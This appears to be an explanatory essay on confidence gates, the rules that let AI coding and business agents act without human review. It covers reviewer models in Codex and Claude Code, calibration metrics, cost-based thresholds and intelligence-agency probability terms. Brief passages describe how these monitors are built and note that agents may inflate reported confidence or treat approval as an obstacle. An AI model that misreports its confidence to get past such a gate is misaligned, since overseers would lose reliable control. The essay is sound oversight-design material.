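# Low, medium or high confidence as the test for letting an AI agent act without review

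## What a confidence gate is

A confidence gate is a rule that lets an AI agent's action proceed without human review if the reported confidence is high enough, and otherwise holds it for a person to review. Confidence can be reported as a word, usually low, medium or high, or as a number from 0 to 100. Developers have built approval rules on both, and OpenAI tried both in one product within a few months.

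An AI agent is a program in which a language model makes a plan, calls tools, reads the results and chooses its next step, sometimes for dozens of steps in a row. A coding agent, for example, opens files, edits them, runs commands and may send the result to a shared server. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an early mistake affects everything the agent does afterwards and is very hard to trace from the final output alone. A check at the end therefore comes late, so a gate checks each action before the agent takes it.

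An agent acts unsupervised when its action takes effect before a person has looked at it. A setting usually determines how much it may do this way. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the settings for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In Manual mode, the agent can do little other than read files without asking. A middle mode also allows file edits and common filesystem commands. In auto mode, almost everything runs without a prompt, and a second model checks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced this mode as the default for most subscription plans. Meta shows the pressure behind such changes. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer there rose 51% while the capacity to review them stayed flat.

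### From proposal to execution

Suppose an agent assigned to repair a nightly billing job concludes that the customer database needs a new column and proposes a command to add it. Before the command runs, the agent, or a second model that reviews its work, reports how confident it is that the change will succeed. Software checks the reported confidence against a rule. If it satisfies the rule, the command runs immediately. Otherwise, the agent pauses, and a person reviews the command and the report before approving, amending or refusing the command.

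Somebody has to define success in advance. "The command ran without an error" and "the billing job worked that night and nobody had to undo the change" have different probabilities, and without a definition, the agent's stated confidence may refer to either. It also matters whether that confidence applies to one action or the whole task. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of success and failures are independent, all 20 succeed only about 67% of the time (0.98^20). In practice, failures are not independent, because each step builds on the agent's earlier output. Lin and colleagues show that good calibration on single steps does not imply good calibration on the whole task.

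A confidence gate also has to specify what happens when a report never arrives. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a separate model to review actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. In an early version of its code, *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, from March 2026, a review that took more than 90 seconds or came back in a garbled format counted as maximum risk and the action did not run, which engineers call failing closed.

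After a refusal, the agent can try again by another route. Without a limit on refusals, even a gate that rarely errs would probably let a bad action through eventually. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation of the current reviewer, Codex aborts the agent's turn after 3 refusals in a row, or after 10 within the last 50 reviews.

### The same action in a word and in a number

For the database change, the agent might report "medium" under a rule that lets only "high" pass, or 72 under a rule with a threshold of 90. The threshold is the lowest probability of success at which acting without review is worth the risk. In both cases, a person reviews the command.

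The first reason to use a word rather than a number is that everyone can understand it, both in the rule and in the log. A word also avoids false precision, since an agent that reports 72 rather than 74 very likely has no evidence that separates the two. And a short scale can be checked against experience sooner. After 300 actions, each of three words might have a hundred outcomes, whereas a 101-point scale would have about three per point if the agent used every point.

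The same numeric confidence score can be used with several thresholds. A score of 72 would pass a threshold of 60 for a change that is easy to reverse, but fail a threshold of 90 for one that is not. Low, medium and high allow only two thresholds. A number can also be used in a calculation with the harm a failure would do and the time a review would take. To use "medium" in that calculation, someone must first decide what probability it stands for.

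Both are forms of verbalized confidence, which a model states in its output, as opposed to a signal read from its internals or from repeated sampling. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, describes the models as frequently overconfident. Neither form should be taken at face value, so whoever runs a gate has to compare the stated confidence with actual outcomes.

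### Calibration and discrimination

How well that comparison works depends on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the observed success rate, so about 80% of all actions reported at 80% should succeed. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures, whatever the stated values are. The table gives invented figures for two different confidence reports on the same 100 actions by one agent.

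| Kind of action | Actions | Succeeded | Success rate | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 50 | 49 | 98% | 80% | 100% |
| Changes to shared code | 30 | 21 | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Database changes | 20 | 10 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% | ECE 0, AUROC 0.50 | ECE 0.165, AUROC 0.82 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the first property. One sorts the actions into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and observed success in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

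ECE = Σ (actions in bin ÷ all actions) × |success rate in bin − average confidence in bin|

Report A puts every action in one bin at 80%, and 80% of them succeeded, so its ECE is 0. Report B's gaps are 2, 25 and 40 percentage points, so its ECE, the weighted average of those gaps, is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.165.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the second. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success got higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Under Report A every pair is a tie, which gives 0.5. Under Report B there are 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of a success and a failure. The success has the higher number in 1,141 of them and the two tie in 338, so the AUROC is (1,141 + 169) ÷ 1,600, or about 0.82.

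Report A is perfectly calibrated but useless for a confidence gate, because it gives all 100 actions the same confidence. A threshold of 95% sends all 100 to a person, while a threshold of 80% lets all 100 run, and 20 fail. The unsupervised share, the fraction of proposed actions that the gate lets through without review, can only be 0% or 100%.

Report B is badly calibrated, and taking its numbers at face value is dangerous. A threshold of 95% lets 80 actions through, of which 10 fail, so the success rate is 87.5% when the operator wanted at least 95%. But actions with higher confidence do succeed more often. An operator who has recorded the outcomes can therefore raise the threshold to 100%, which lets 50 actions run without review, of which one fails. They could also relabel the confidence values, changing 100% to 98%, 95% to 70% and 90% to 50%. That would reduce the ECE to 0 and leave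 the AUROC unchanged. Relabeling doesn't help Report A, because it gives every action the same confidence.

A three-level report could rank and gate these actions as well as Report B does. If the agent called the routine edits "high", the shared code "medium" and the database changes "low", the AUROC would again be 0.82, and the rule "only high passes" would let through the same 50 actions. ECE couldn't be calculated, though, until someone gave each word a probability. The extra detail in a numeric score would help only if it separated actions within a row, for instance by marking the one routine edit that failed.

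Averages of this kind can also be misleading. Lin and colleagues measured the confidence of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that pooling all the measurements could hide overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. An agent can also have an ECE near zero while understating its chances on easy actions and overstating them on hard ones, because the two errors can cancel within a bin.

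### Confidence in success and risk of harm

Much of what developers have documented as automatic approval measures the risk of an action, meaning how much damage it could do and how likely that damage is, rather than confidence that the action will succeed. An untested command that tidies a scratch folder may well fail but would do little harm, so it deserves low confidence and a low risk score. A command that erases the production database deserves a high risk score even though it also deserves high confidence, because it will almost certainly work. High confidence is also a reason to proceed, while high risk is a reason to stop.

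Codex is the best-documented case. The agent works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, where by default it can edit files in its own folder but not reach the network. The reviewing model approves or denies any action outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user.

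Unsupervised actions made up 99% of those that reached the reviewer, and 99.93% of all 10,000. Neither figure shows that the gate is any good, because a gate that approved everything would score 100%. To judge the gate, one needs to know how many bad actions it stops. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible.

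The score behind those decisions has changed form. In *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, the reviewer returned both a risk level (low, medium or high) and a risk score from 0 to 100, and the software approved the action if the score was below 80, regardless of the level. A comment in the code equates scores under 80 with low and medium risk, but neither the reviewer's instructions nor the output format defined which scores were "high", so the software would have approved an action rated "high" with a score of 79.

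By April, the listed output no longer included the number. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) lists four risk words, with "critical" added at the top, and a separate word for how far the user had authorized the action. According to *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026), low- and medium-risk actions can proceed where policy allows, high-risk actions need sufficient authorization, and critical-risk actions are never approved. This looks like an improvement because it separates risk from authorization, and the switch from a number to words has little to do with it. The March instructions told the reviewer to treat an explicit request from the user as lowering the risk, so one score covered both. With the later output, someone reading the log can see which of the two decided the case.

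Auto mode in Claude Code also assesses risk. Anthropic says the mode's classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. This check doesn't cover whether an action will achieve what the user wanted, so an agent can pass it with an edit that poses none of these risks but breaks the program.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent rewarded in training for finishing its task is under pressure to treat an approval step as one more obstacle. A separate model has only the approval to decide. This argument for having a separate model report, rather than the acting agent, applies to confidence in success as much as to risk.

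Security triage, the sorting of alerts by urgency, can use categories without a confidence gate. OpenAI (2026) describes an AI agent that examines alerts about unusual behavior by Codex and helps sort them into expected behavior, benign mistakes and activity that warrants escalation. These categories describe the event, not the agent's confidence or a score for a proposed action, and the analysis goes to the security team for review.

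The automated code review plugin described in Anthropic's *Code Review* uses an explicit confidence score. Five agents look for problems in a proposed code change, and each finding gets a score from 0 to 100. The plugin posts findings that score 80 or more as comments, and users can change that threshold. This is a filter rather than a full gate, because nobody sees the findings below the threshold, and a wrong comment wastes a few minutes of a developer's time, which is much less harmful than losing a database. The score doesn't determine whether the change is approved. In Anthropic's separate, paid review service, a person still makes that decision, according to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*.

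The plugin's 80 is the minimum confidence that a finding is real, while the 80 in the early Codex code is the maximum risk allowed for an action. The plugin's documentation, *Code Review Plugin*, describes the scores 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and its descriptions mix how sure the agent is with how much the problem matters. "Highly confident" describes a score of 75, which is below the cutoff. If the scoring agent uses only these five values, a finding must score 100 to be posted.

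## Setting the threshold from the costs of error and review

Whether the threshold should be 80 or 98 depends on how much the operator loses when an action fails and how much it costs to have a person review the action first. With a figure for each, the operator can work out the threshold in a short calculation.

Suppose an action has probability p of succeeding, a failure costs L, a review costs r, and the reviewer catches a fraction d of the errors. If the action runs without review, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. With a review, the operator pays r whatever happens and still bears the failures that the reviewer misses, which adds (1 − p)(1 − d)L. Acting alone is therefore cheaper when

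(1 − p)L < r + (1 − p)(1 − d)L

Moving the last term to the left gives (1 − p)dL < r, and solving for p gives the rule:

act alone when p > 1 − r/(dL)

If an action succeeds with probability p, a failure costs L, and a reviewer catches a fraction d of failures, then a review prevents an average loss of (1 − p)dL. The operator should pay for a review whenever that loss exceeds the cost of the review. With a perfect reviewer (d = 1), the threshold for acting without review is 80% if a failure costs five times as much as a review, and 98% if it costs fifty times as much.

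*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that, for agents built on language models, 1 − r/L is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost when the reviewer is perfect and the agent's probabilities are correct. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) finds that, under some conditions, a sharp threshold is also the overseer's best rule in the paper's model, but it gives an agent that values autonomy a reason to inflate the confidence it reports.

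The rule is much older than AI agents. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best way for a pattern-recognition system to decline to classify an input. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states Chow's rule as rejecting an input when the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold t, which depends on the relative costs of error and rejection. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, then t = 1 − c. For an agent, a rejection is a review and c is r/L, which gives the formula above with a perfect reviewer.

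Chow's rule only requires knowing whether p is above a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8. The decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

### Putting figures on the costs

The cost of a review is easier to estimate than the cost of an error. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, multiplies the reviewers' total time by their hourly rate. A six-minute review at $40 an hour, for example, costs $4. An operator may want to add something for the delay while the agent or a customer waits.

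L is the average cost of an uncaught failure, including the cost of fixing it. Even if failures vary widely in cost, an average is good enough as long as the operator minds one $2,000 loss no more than ten $200 losses. This no longer holds when a single loss could put the operator out of business.

Running the formula backward can check thresholds that are given without a derivation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a medical agent escalate when its probability of success falls below 0.9, and suggests that 0.5 is tolerable for an agent that summarizes content. With a perfect reviewer, a threshold of 0.9 implies that a medical error costs only ten times as much as a review. If a doctor's review costs $50, the implied cost of an error is $500, which seems far too low for most medical decisions.

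A reviewer who catches a smaller fraction d of errors lowers the threshold, because each review saves less money on average. With L = $200 and r = $4, the threshold is 0.98 for a perfect reviewer, 0.975 for one who catches 80% of errors and 0.96 for one who catches half. If dL is less than r, a review always costs more than it saves. If reviewers also wrongly block a fraction f of good actions, at a cost of G each, the threshold becomes (dL − r)/(dL + fG). With d = 1, f = 2% and G = $50, that is about 0.975.

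The threshold is different when a model hands its task over instead of having its work checked. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) considers a small model that can pass its task to a stronger one. Suppose the stronger model is right with probability q, the handover costs γ and a wrong answer costs L. At the last moment before it answers, the small model should hand over if its own chance of success is below q − γ/L. With q = 0.9, γ = $4 and L = $200, the threshold is 0.88. With the same costs, the threshold for review by someone who catches 90% of errors is 0.978. The handover threshold is lower because the stronger model can fail on tasks that the small model would have got right, whereas a reviewer whose only mistakes are missed errors leaves correct work unchanged.

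### Ten thousand refunds

An online shop has an agent that issues 10,000 refunds a month. A wrong refund costs the shop $200, a review costs $4, and the reviewers catch every error, so the threshold is 1 − 4/200 = 0.98. The refunds fall into three groups with different true success rates.

| Refunds | Number | True success rate | Expected cost of one without review | Cost of one with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
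| Routine | 5,000 | 99.5% | $1 | $4 |
| Unusual | 3,000 | 97% | $6 | $4 |
| Disputed | 2,000 | 80% | $40 | $4 |

Reviewing every refund costs $40,000 a month, and reviewing none costs $103,000. If the gate uses the exact probabilities of error, the routine refunds go through without review and the other 5,000 go to a person. This costs $5,000 in errors on the routine refunds and $20,000 in review, or $25,000 a month in total.

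Suppose the agent reports only low, medium or high confidence, and only refunds rated "high" run without review. If the agent rates both the routine and the unusual refunds "high", the cost is $5,000 + $18,000 for those refunds and $8,000 for reviewing the disputed ones, or $31,000 in all. If the shop instead defines "high" as a success rate of at least 98%, and the agent applies that definition correctly, a person reviews the unusual refunds and the cost is $25,000, the same as with exact probabilities.

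Adding levels would not have helped by itself, because with a single threshold only the position of the edge matters. A five-level scale with edges at 50%, 70%, 90% and 96% puts the routine and unusual refunds together in its top level, so a gate that passes only that level costs $31,000. With a two-level scale whose edge is at 98%, the gate costs $25,000.

The threshold doesn't have to be exact, because no group has a success rate between 97% and 99.5% and any threshold in that gap produces the same decisions. The shop would get the right result with any estimate of L from about $134 to just under $800. If it put L at $100, the threshold would be 96% and the unusual refunds would run without review, which would cost an extra $6,000 a month. If it put L at $1,000, the threshold would be 99.6% and a person would review everything, which would cost an extra $15,000.

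Most of the cost remains even when the probabilities are exact. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) analyzes the same choice between reviewing an answer and releasing it, and distinguishes a forecaster who knows the true probability from one who knows the outcome. Here, 515 refunds fail in an average month (25 routine, 90 unusual and 400 disputed). Someone who knew which refunds would fail would review only those, at a cost of $2,060. The remaining $22,940 comes from not being able to tell good refunds from bad ones within a group.

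### Average and marginal success

Of the 8,000 refunds in the wide "high" category, 3,000 should have gone to a person because their success rate is 97%, below the threshold of 98%. The category still looks fine in the shop's records because 7,885 of its refunds succeed, an overall success rate of 98.6%.

The average is only enough to decide between letting the whole category run and reviewing all of it. At an average of 98.6%, an unreviewed refund costs $2.88, which is less than the $4 cost of a review, so letting them all run is the better of those two options. But skipping review saves $3 on each routine refund and loses $2 on each unusual one. The savings total $15,000 and the losses total $6,000, and the shop could have avoided those losses by reviewing only the unusual refunds.

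A category can be much worse than this and still pass. Adding 416 disputed refunds, which have a success rate of 80%, to the 5,000 routine ones still leaves an average of 98.0%. Each disputed refund that runs without review costs $36 more than a review, so the 416 of them lose $14,976, almost all of what the routine refunds saved. When a category's average equals the threshold, letting it run costs exactly as much as reviewing all of it.

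The right threshold depends on the least certain action that the gate still lets through. Hellman and Raviv give formulas for the share of inputs that a system rejects and the share that it gets wrong at each threshold t. Differentiating them shows that each additional rejection at the threshold removes 1 − t errors on average. At t = 0.98, one more review prevents 0.02 errors, which at $200 per error saves $4, the price of the review. Raising the threshold is therefore worthwhile up to 0.98, after which each extra review costs more than it saves.

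To check the lower edge of the "high" category, the shop would have to look at the outcomes of refunds near that edge. A three-level report makes this difficult because every refund in the category is logged as "high". The shop needs another way to split the category, such as by type of refund or by a numeric confidence report that it records but doesn't use to decide which refunds to review.

### Actions with different stakes

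Most agents take more than one kind of action. Suppose the shop's agent also grants small goodwill credits, where an error costs $40, and approves large payouts to suppliers, where an error costs $4,000. If a review still costs $4, the threshold is 0.90 for the credits and 0.999 for the payouts.

The same probability now calls for different treatment depending on the action. At 97%, a credit should run without review, since its expected loss is $1.20, but a refund should be reviewed. At 99.5%, a refund should run without review, but a payout should be reviewed because its expected loss is $20.

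A scale of k ordered levels divides the range from 0 to 1 into k intervals, with k − 1 edges between them. A gate can separate actions only at an edge. If a threshold lies inside a level, that level contains some actions that should run and some that shouldn't, and the gate has to treat them alike. So k levels can serve at most k − 1 different thresholds exactly. With low, medium and high, the shop can serve two of its three thresholds and needs a fourth level for the third. However, if no action happens to have a success rate between two of the thresholds, one edge can serve both.

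If the shop has to keep three levels, it should probably give up the strictest threshold. It could set the edges at 0.90 and 0.98 and review every payout. An unnecessary review wastes at most $4, so with 100 payouts a month the shop would waste at most $400. Letting "high" payouts run without review would be far riskier, because a payout with a 98% chance of success has an expected loss of $80.

Numeric reports have the same problem on a smaller scale. Whole percentages from 0 to 100 give 101 levels with 100 boundaries between them, but none at 99.9%. If the agent rounds to the nearest whole number, a report of 100 covers everything from 99.5% up. To apply the 99.9% threshold for payouts, the shop would have to ask for a decimal place or define 100 as "at least 99.9%".

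### Why a coarser report is never worth more

The refund example shows that a word can be worth as much as an exact probability. It can't be worth more if it is just the probability with some detail removed and the operator knows what both mean. This follows from a general result by the statistician David Blackwell.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, compares two sources of information about an unknown state of the world. Source A is more informative than source B if, in every decision problem, any set of expected losses attainable with B is also attainable with A. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever someone who sees only A's output could generate B's output from it, by a fixed rule or with a random draw. For example, a confidence number is more informative than a word such as "high", because anyone who has the number and the definition of "high" can work out the word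 and make the same decision as someone who has only the word.

When there are only two possible states, such as success and failure, *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) describes the comparison in terms of two kinds of error. For a gate, these are the failures it lets through and the successes it holds up. With exact probabilities, the shop can pass only the routine refunds, which lets through 25 failures and holds up 4,510 successes, or it can pass the unusual refunds as well, which lets through 115 failures and holds up 1,600 successes. With the wide "high" category, the shop can pass both kinds of refund, everything, or nothing. It can't pass only the routine refunds, even though that is the best option when reviews cost little compared with errors.

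One condition on this result is that the word is a coarser version of the number, which may not hold in practice. A model that answers "high" hasn't necessarily produced a number and rounded it, and its word may reflect a better or worse judgment than its number would have. The theorem doesn't cover that case. It also doesn't give the size of the loss, which researchers have measured by rounding human forecasts.

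The other condition is that the operator knows what the reports mean. Suppose the agent overstates every probability by 1.5 percentage points, capped at 100%. It then reports 98.5% for the unusual refunds, the gate lets them through, and the shop pays $31,000, as it did with the wide "high" category. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias shifts the effective threshold by the same amount, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias. An operator who knew about the bias could raise the cutoff to 99.5% and bring the cost back to $25,000. Without that knowledge, an operator who took the numbers at face value would do better using a category such as "high" with a well-chosen boundary.

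### Scores that average over thresholds

Developers often use a general score to compare confidence reports. One example is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. Schervish, in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), found that each proper scoring rule is a mixture of the losses from simple yes-or-no decisions at different thresholds.

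For a single threshold t, the avoidable loss is the cost beyond what someone who knew the outcome would have paid. If a failed action ran without review, the avoidable loss is L − r, or t as a share of L, because that person would have paid r for the review. If a successful action went to review, the avoidable loss is r, or 1 − t as a share of L. For refunds, the two losses are $196 and $4. In all other cases the avoidable loss is zero. This loss is also a proper score, but a crude one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that it can't distinguish between two forecasts on the same side of the threshold.

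To get a finer score, one adds up these losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1, giving each threshold a weight. Any choice of weights that aren't negative produces a proper score, and every sufficiently regular proper score arises in this way. A weight of 2 at every threshold gives the Brier score. For a report q, the penalty is

- after a success: ∫ from q to 1 of 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − q)²
- after a failure: ∫ from 0 to q of 2t dt = q²

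A weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) gives the logarithmic score, with penalties of −ln q and −ln(1 − q). The weight grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1, so mistakes at extreme thresholds count for much more.

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) interprets the weights as describing the decisions someone expects to face. The weight at a threshold is the probability of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the stakes of that decision. The Brier score suits someone who is equally likely to face any threshold, with equal stakes at each, and very few gate operators are in that position. The shop's thresholds are 0.90, 0.98 and 0.999, but 90% of the Brier score's weight falls on thresholds below 0.90, where the shop never makes a decision.

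Suppose the routine and unusual refunds are all reported at their average probability of 98.6% instead of their exact probabilities. The Brier score rises by about 0.3%, from 0.0432 to 0.0433, and the logarithmic score by 2.6%, from 0.156 to 0.160. The shop's costs rise by 24%, from $25,000 to $31,000. Someone who looked only at the Brier score would conclude that the wide category was harmless.

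Tammet and colleagues show the same effect in simulations that compare several formulas for combining two probability reports into one. When a review cost half as much as the error it prevented, four of the formulas led to the same decisions and therefore the same costs. When a review cost a fifth as much as the error, in a setting where multiplying the odds was the correct method, simple averaging had an avoidable cost of 0.182 per decision, compared with a minimum of 0.165. Testing formulas at only one threshold can therefore miss a difference that raises costs at another.

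Choosing different weights can fix this or make it worse. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes a family of scores for agents whose weights follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1. One of them, Beta(2,4), gives more weight to low thresholds to penalize agents that report a high chance of success and then fail. But less than 0.05% of its weight lies above 0.90, so the errors that matter to the shop would barely affect the score. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes a method better suited to an operator who knows the range of the stakes. The operator replaces any report outside that range with the nearest end of it, then applies an ordinary proper score. With a range of 0.90 to 0.999, a report of 30% would count as 90%, since the gate sends the action to review in either case.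 An operator who knows each threshold exactly can go further and add up the costs in dollars.

### Three ways to serve several thresholds

The shop can define "high" confidence separately for each type of action, as at least 90% for credits, 98% for refunds and 99.9% for payouts. The gate then needs only two levels, however many types there are. Chow's rule covers this case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the cost of rejection as c(x), which can differ from case to case, so the threshold becomes 1 − c(x).

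Separate thresholds for different types of decision also help when the agent misjudges its own accuracy more on some types than on others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of how to classify remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a different threshold for each class. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found biases that would call for separate thresholds. On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some decisions about toxic comments, so no single correction could fix both.

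The drawback is that the meaning of "high" now depends on the type of action. Anyone who reads the log has to know the type, and a success rate for all "high" actions together is meaningless. The shop also has to collect outcomes for each type separately, which takes longer.

**Asking whether the threshold is met.** The shop can replace the low, medium and high scale with the question "Is the probability that this refund is correct at least 98%?" This puts the cutoff at the threshold the shop wants, and when costs change, the shop changes only the number in the question. However, the answers may not help it assess a different threshold. If L doubles next month, the shop can't use last month's answers to work out how a gate at 0.99 would have performed, as it could with numeric reports.

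An operator who asks a model only "Should a person look at this?" gets whatever threshold the model happens to have, so it is important to state one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, told them how accurate a simple statistical rule was in cases of that kind, and asked them whether to act or escalate, without mentioning costs. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the accuracy was 53%, and Llama 4 Maverick when it was 92%. For two other models, the estimated accuracy at which they would escalate half the time was above 100%. Neither model size nor design predicted these thresholds.

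Telling the models about costs helped, mainly when they also reasoned at length before answering. When a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, the right threshold was 75%. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, chose correctly 62% of the time without the cost information, 64% with it and 79% when it also reasoned at length. For GPT-5-mini the figures were 65%, 76% and 87%. Newer and larger models may do better. After the researchers trained the Qwen model to work through the expected costs step by step, it chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of decision it had not seen in training.

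But the researchers had supplied the accuracy. When they removed it, the trained model made up its own figures and its score fell to about 84%. Ordinary software can do the arithmetic without error. The gate needs a good estimate of p from the agent, and asking a yes-or-no question gets that no more reliably than asking for a number.

**A middle level that triggers a cheaper check.** So far, both "low" and "medium" have sent the action to a person. "Medium" could instead trigger a check that costs less than a human review, such as a second model or an automated test, if one is available. If the check costs s and catches a fraction e of the errors, the expected cost of using it is s + (1 − p)(1 − e)L. It is worth having for at least some actions if s/e is less than r/d, which means that it costs less per error caught than a human review does.

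If the cheap check on refunds costs $1 and catches 80% of errors, a refund should run alone above 99.375% confidence, get the check between 92.5% and 99.375%, and go to a person below 92.5%. Neither threshold is at 98%, so an operator who adds a middle level also has to move the threshold for "high". The routine refunds still run alone, for $5,000. The unusual ones now cost $2.20 each instead of $4, or $6,600 in total, and the disputed ones still cost $8,000. The total is $19,600, compared with $25,000 for the best gate without the cheap check. Having a person review the errors that the check flags adds about $290 a month, and false alarms cost another $4 each.

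Of the three remedies, only this one lowers the cost below $25,000 without a better estimate of p. But it uses both cutoffs of a three-level scale for one type of action, so the credits and payouts would still need their own cutoffs. The check also has to be independent enough of the agent, because a second model that tends to make the same mistakes will miss many of the errors that matter. If it catches fewer than half of those errors among the unusual refunds, a person should review those refunds instead.

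## How intelligence agencies define words for probability and confidence

A rule that lets an AI agent act without review only when it reports "high" confidence won't work as the operator intends unless the agent and the operator mean the same probability by "high". In 1951, a group of US intelligence officials discovered that they disagreed about the probability meant by a phrase they had all just approved. Agencies have since set fixed probability ranges for words such as "likely". They also use a separate scale of low, moderate and high confidence, which doesn't measure probability.

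### "Serious possibility" and "fair chance"

In March 1951, the US Office of National Estimates, which wrote joint assessments for senior officials, called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent, a member of the board that had worked on the estimate, answered 65 to 35 that an attack would happen. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

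The board hadn't noticed the disagreement because the phrase was vague enough for everyone to accept. If the draft had given the odds as 65%, the member who was thinking of 20% would have objected. Two analysts who later wrote a report together also thought they agreed when they said a cease-fire "could be broken within a week", but one meant a chance of about 30% and the other about 80%.

The Bay of Pigs invasion more closely resembles a confidence gate, because one group reported the chance that an action would succeed and another decided whether to go ahead. In early 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and bring down Fidel Castro, and reported that it had a "fair chance" of ultimate success. Brigadier General David Gray, who led the review, later said this meant odds of about three to one against, but the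 report did not include the figure. President Kennedy approved the invasion, and it collapsed within three days that April. He might have approved it even if the report had given a number, since he had political reasons to proceed and the CIA changed the plan after the review. But the phrase "fair chance" made it easy to overlook that the reviewers expected the plan to fail.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the vocabulary. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, then decided that the evidence could never support such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them anyway. On the second attempt they started from the odds and used five levels:

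- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

A test for letting an AI agent act without review should also start with numbers. The numerical cutoffs should depend on the harm an error would cause and the effort review would take, and the labels "low", "medium" and "high" should be assigned afterwards.

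Two of Kent's other rules are useful for agents. He reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and he banned modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct" in front of it. He also warned against stacking qualifiers. If "we believe" and "likely" each stand for 75%, "we believe it is likely" comes to 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, which is almost never what the writer means. An agent that reports "fairly confident that this will probably work" creates the same problem for whoever reads its log.

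### The US and UK scales

The current US standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Analysts who express a probability must choose a term from one of two sets of seven, and both sets correspond to the same seven percentage ranges. Later amendments did not change these ranges. The British equivalent is the Probability Yardstick in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

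| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| likely, probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | about 55–75% |
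| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% |
| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The US ranges share their edges, so 80% is both "likely" and "very likely". The UK ranges have gaps, so there is no term for 50%, 78% or 92%. Defence Intelligence (2023), the British military agency that developed the first version of the yardstick, says the gaps are meant to avoid a false impression of accuracy. The gaps may be reasonable for a human reader, who will treat 78% as close enough to "likely", but software that decides whether an action runs needs a rule for every value, including the edges.

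The same word can also cover different ranges in different organizations. On NATO's five-level scale, "likely" covers 60% to 90%. An event with a probability of 85% is "likely" in a NATO report, "highly likely" in a British one and "very likely" in an American one.

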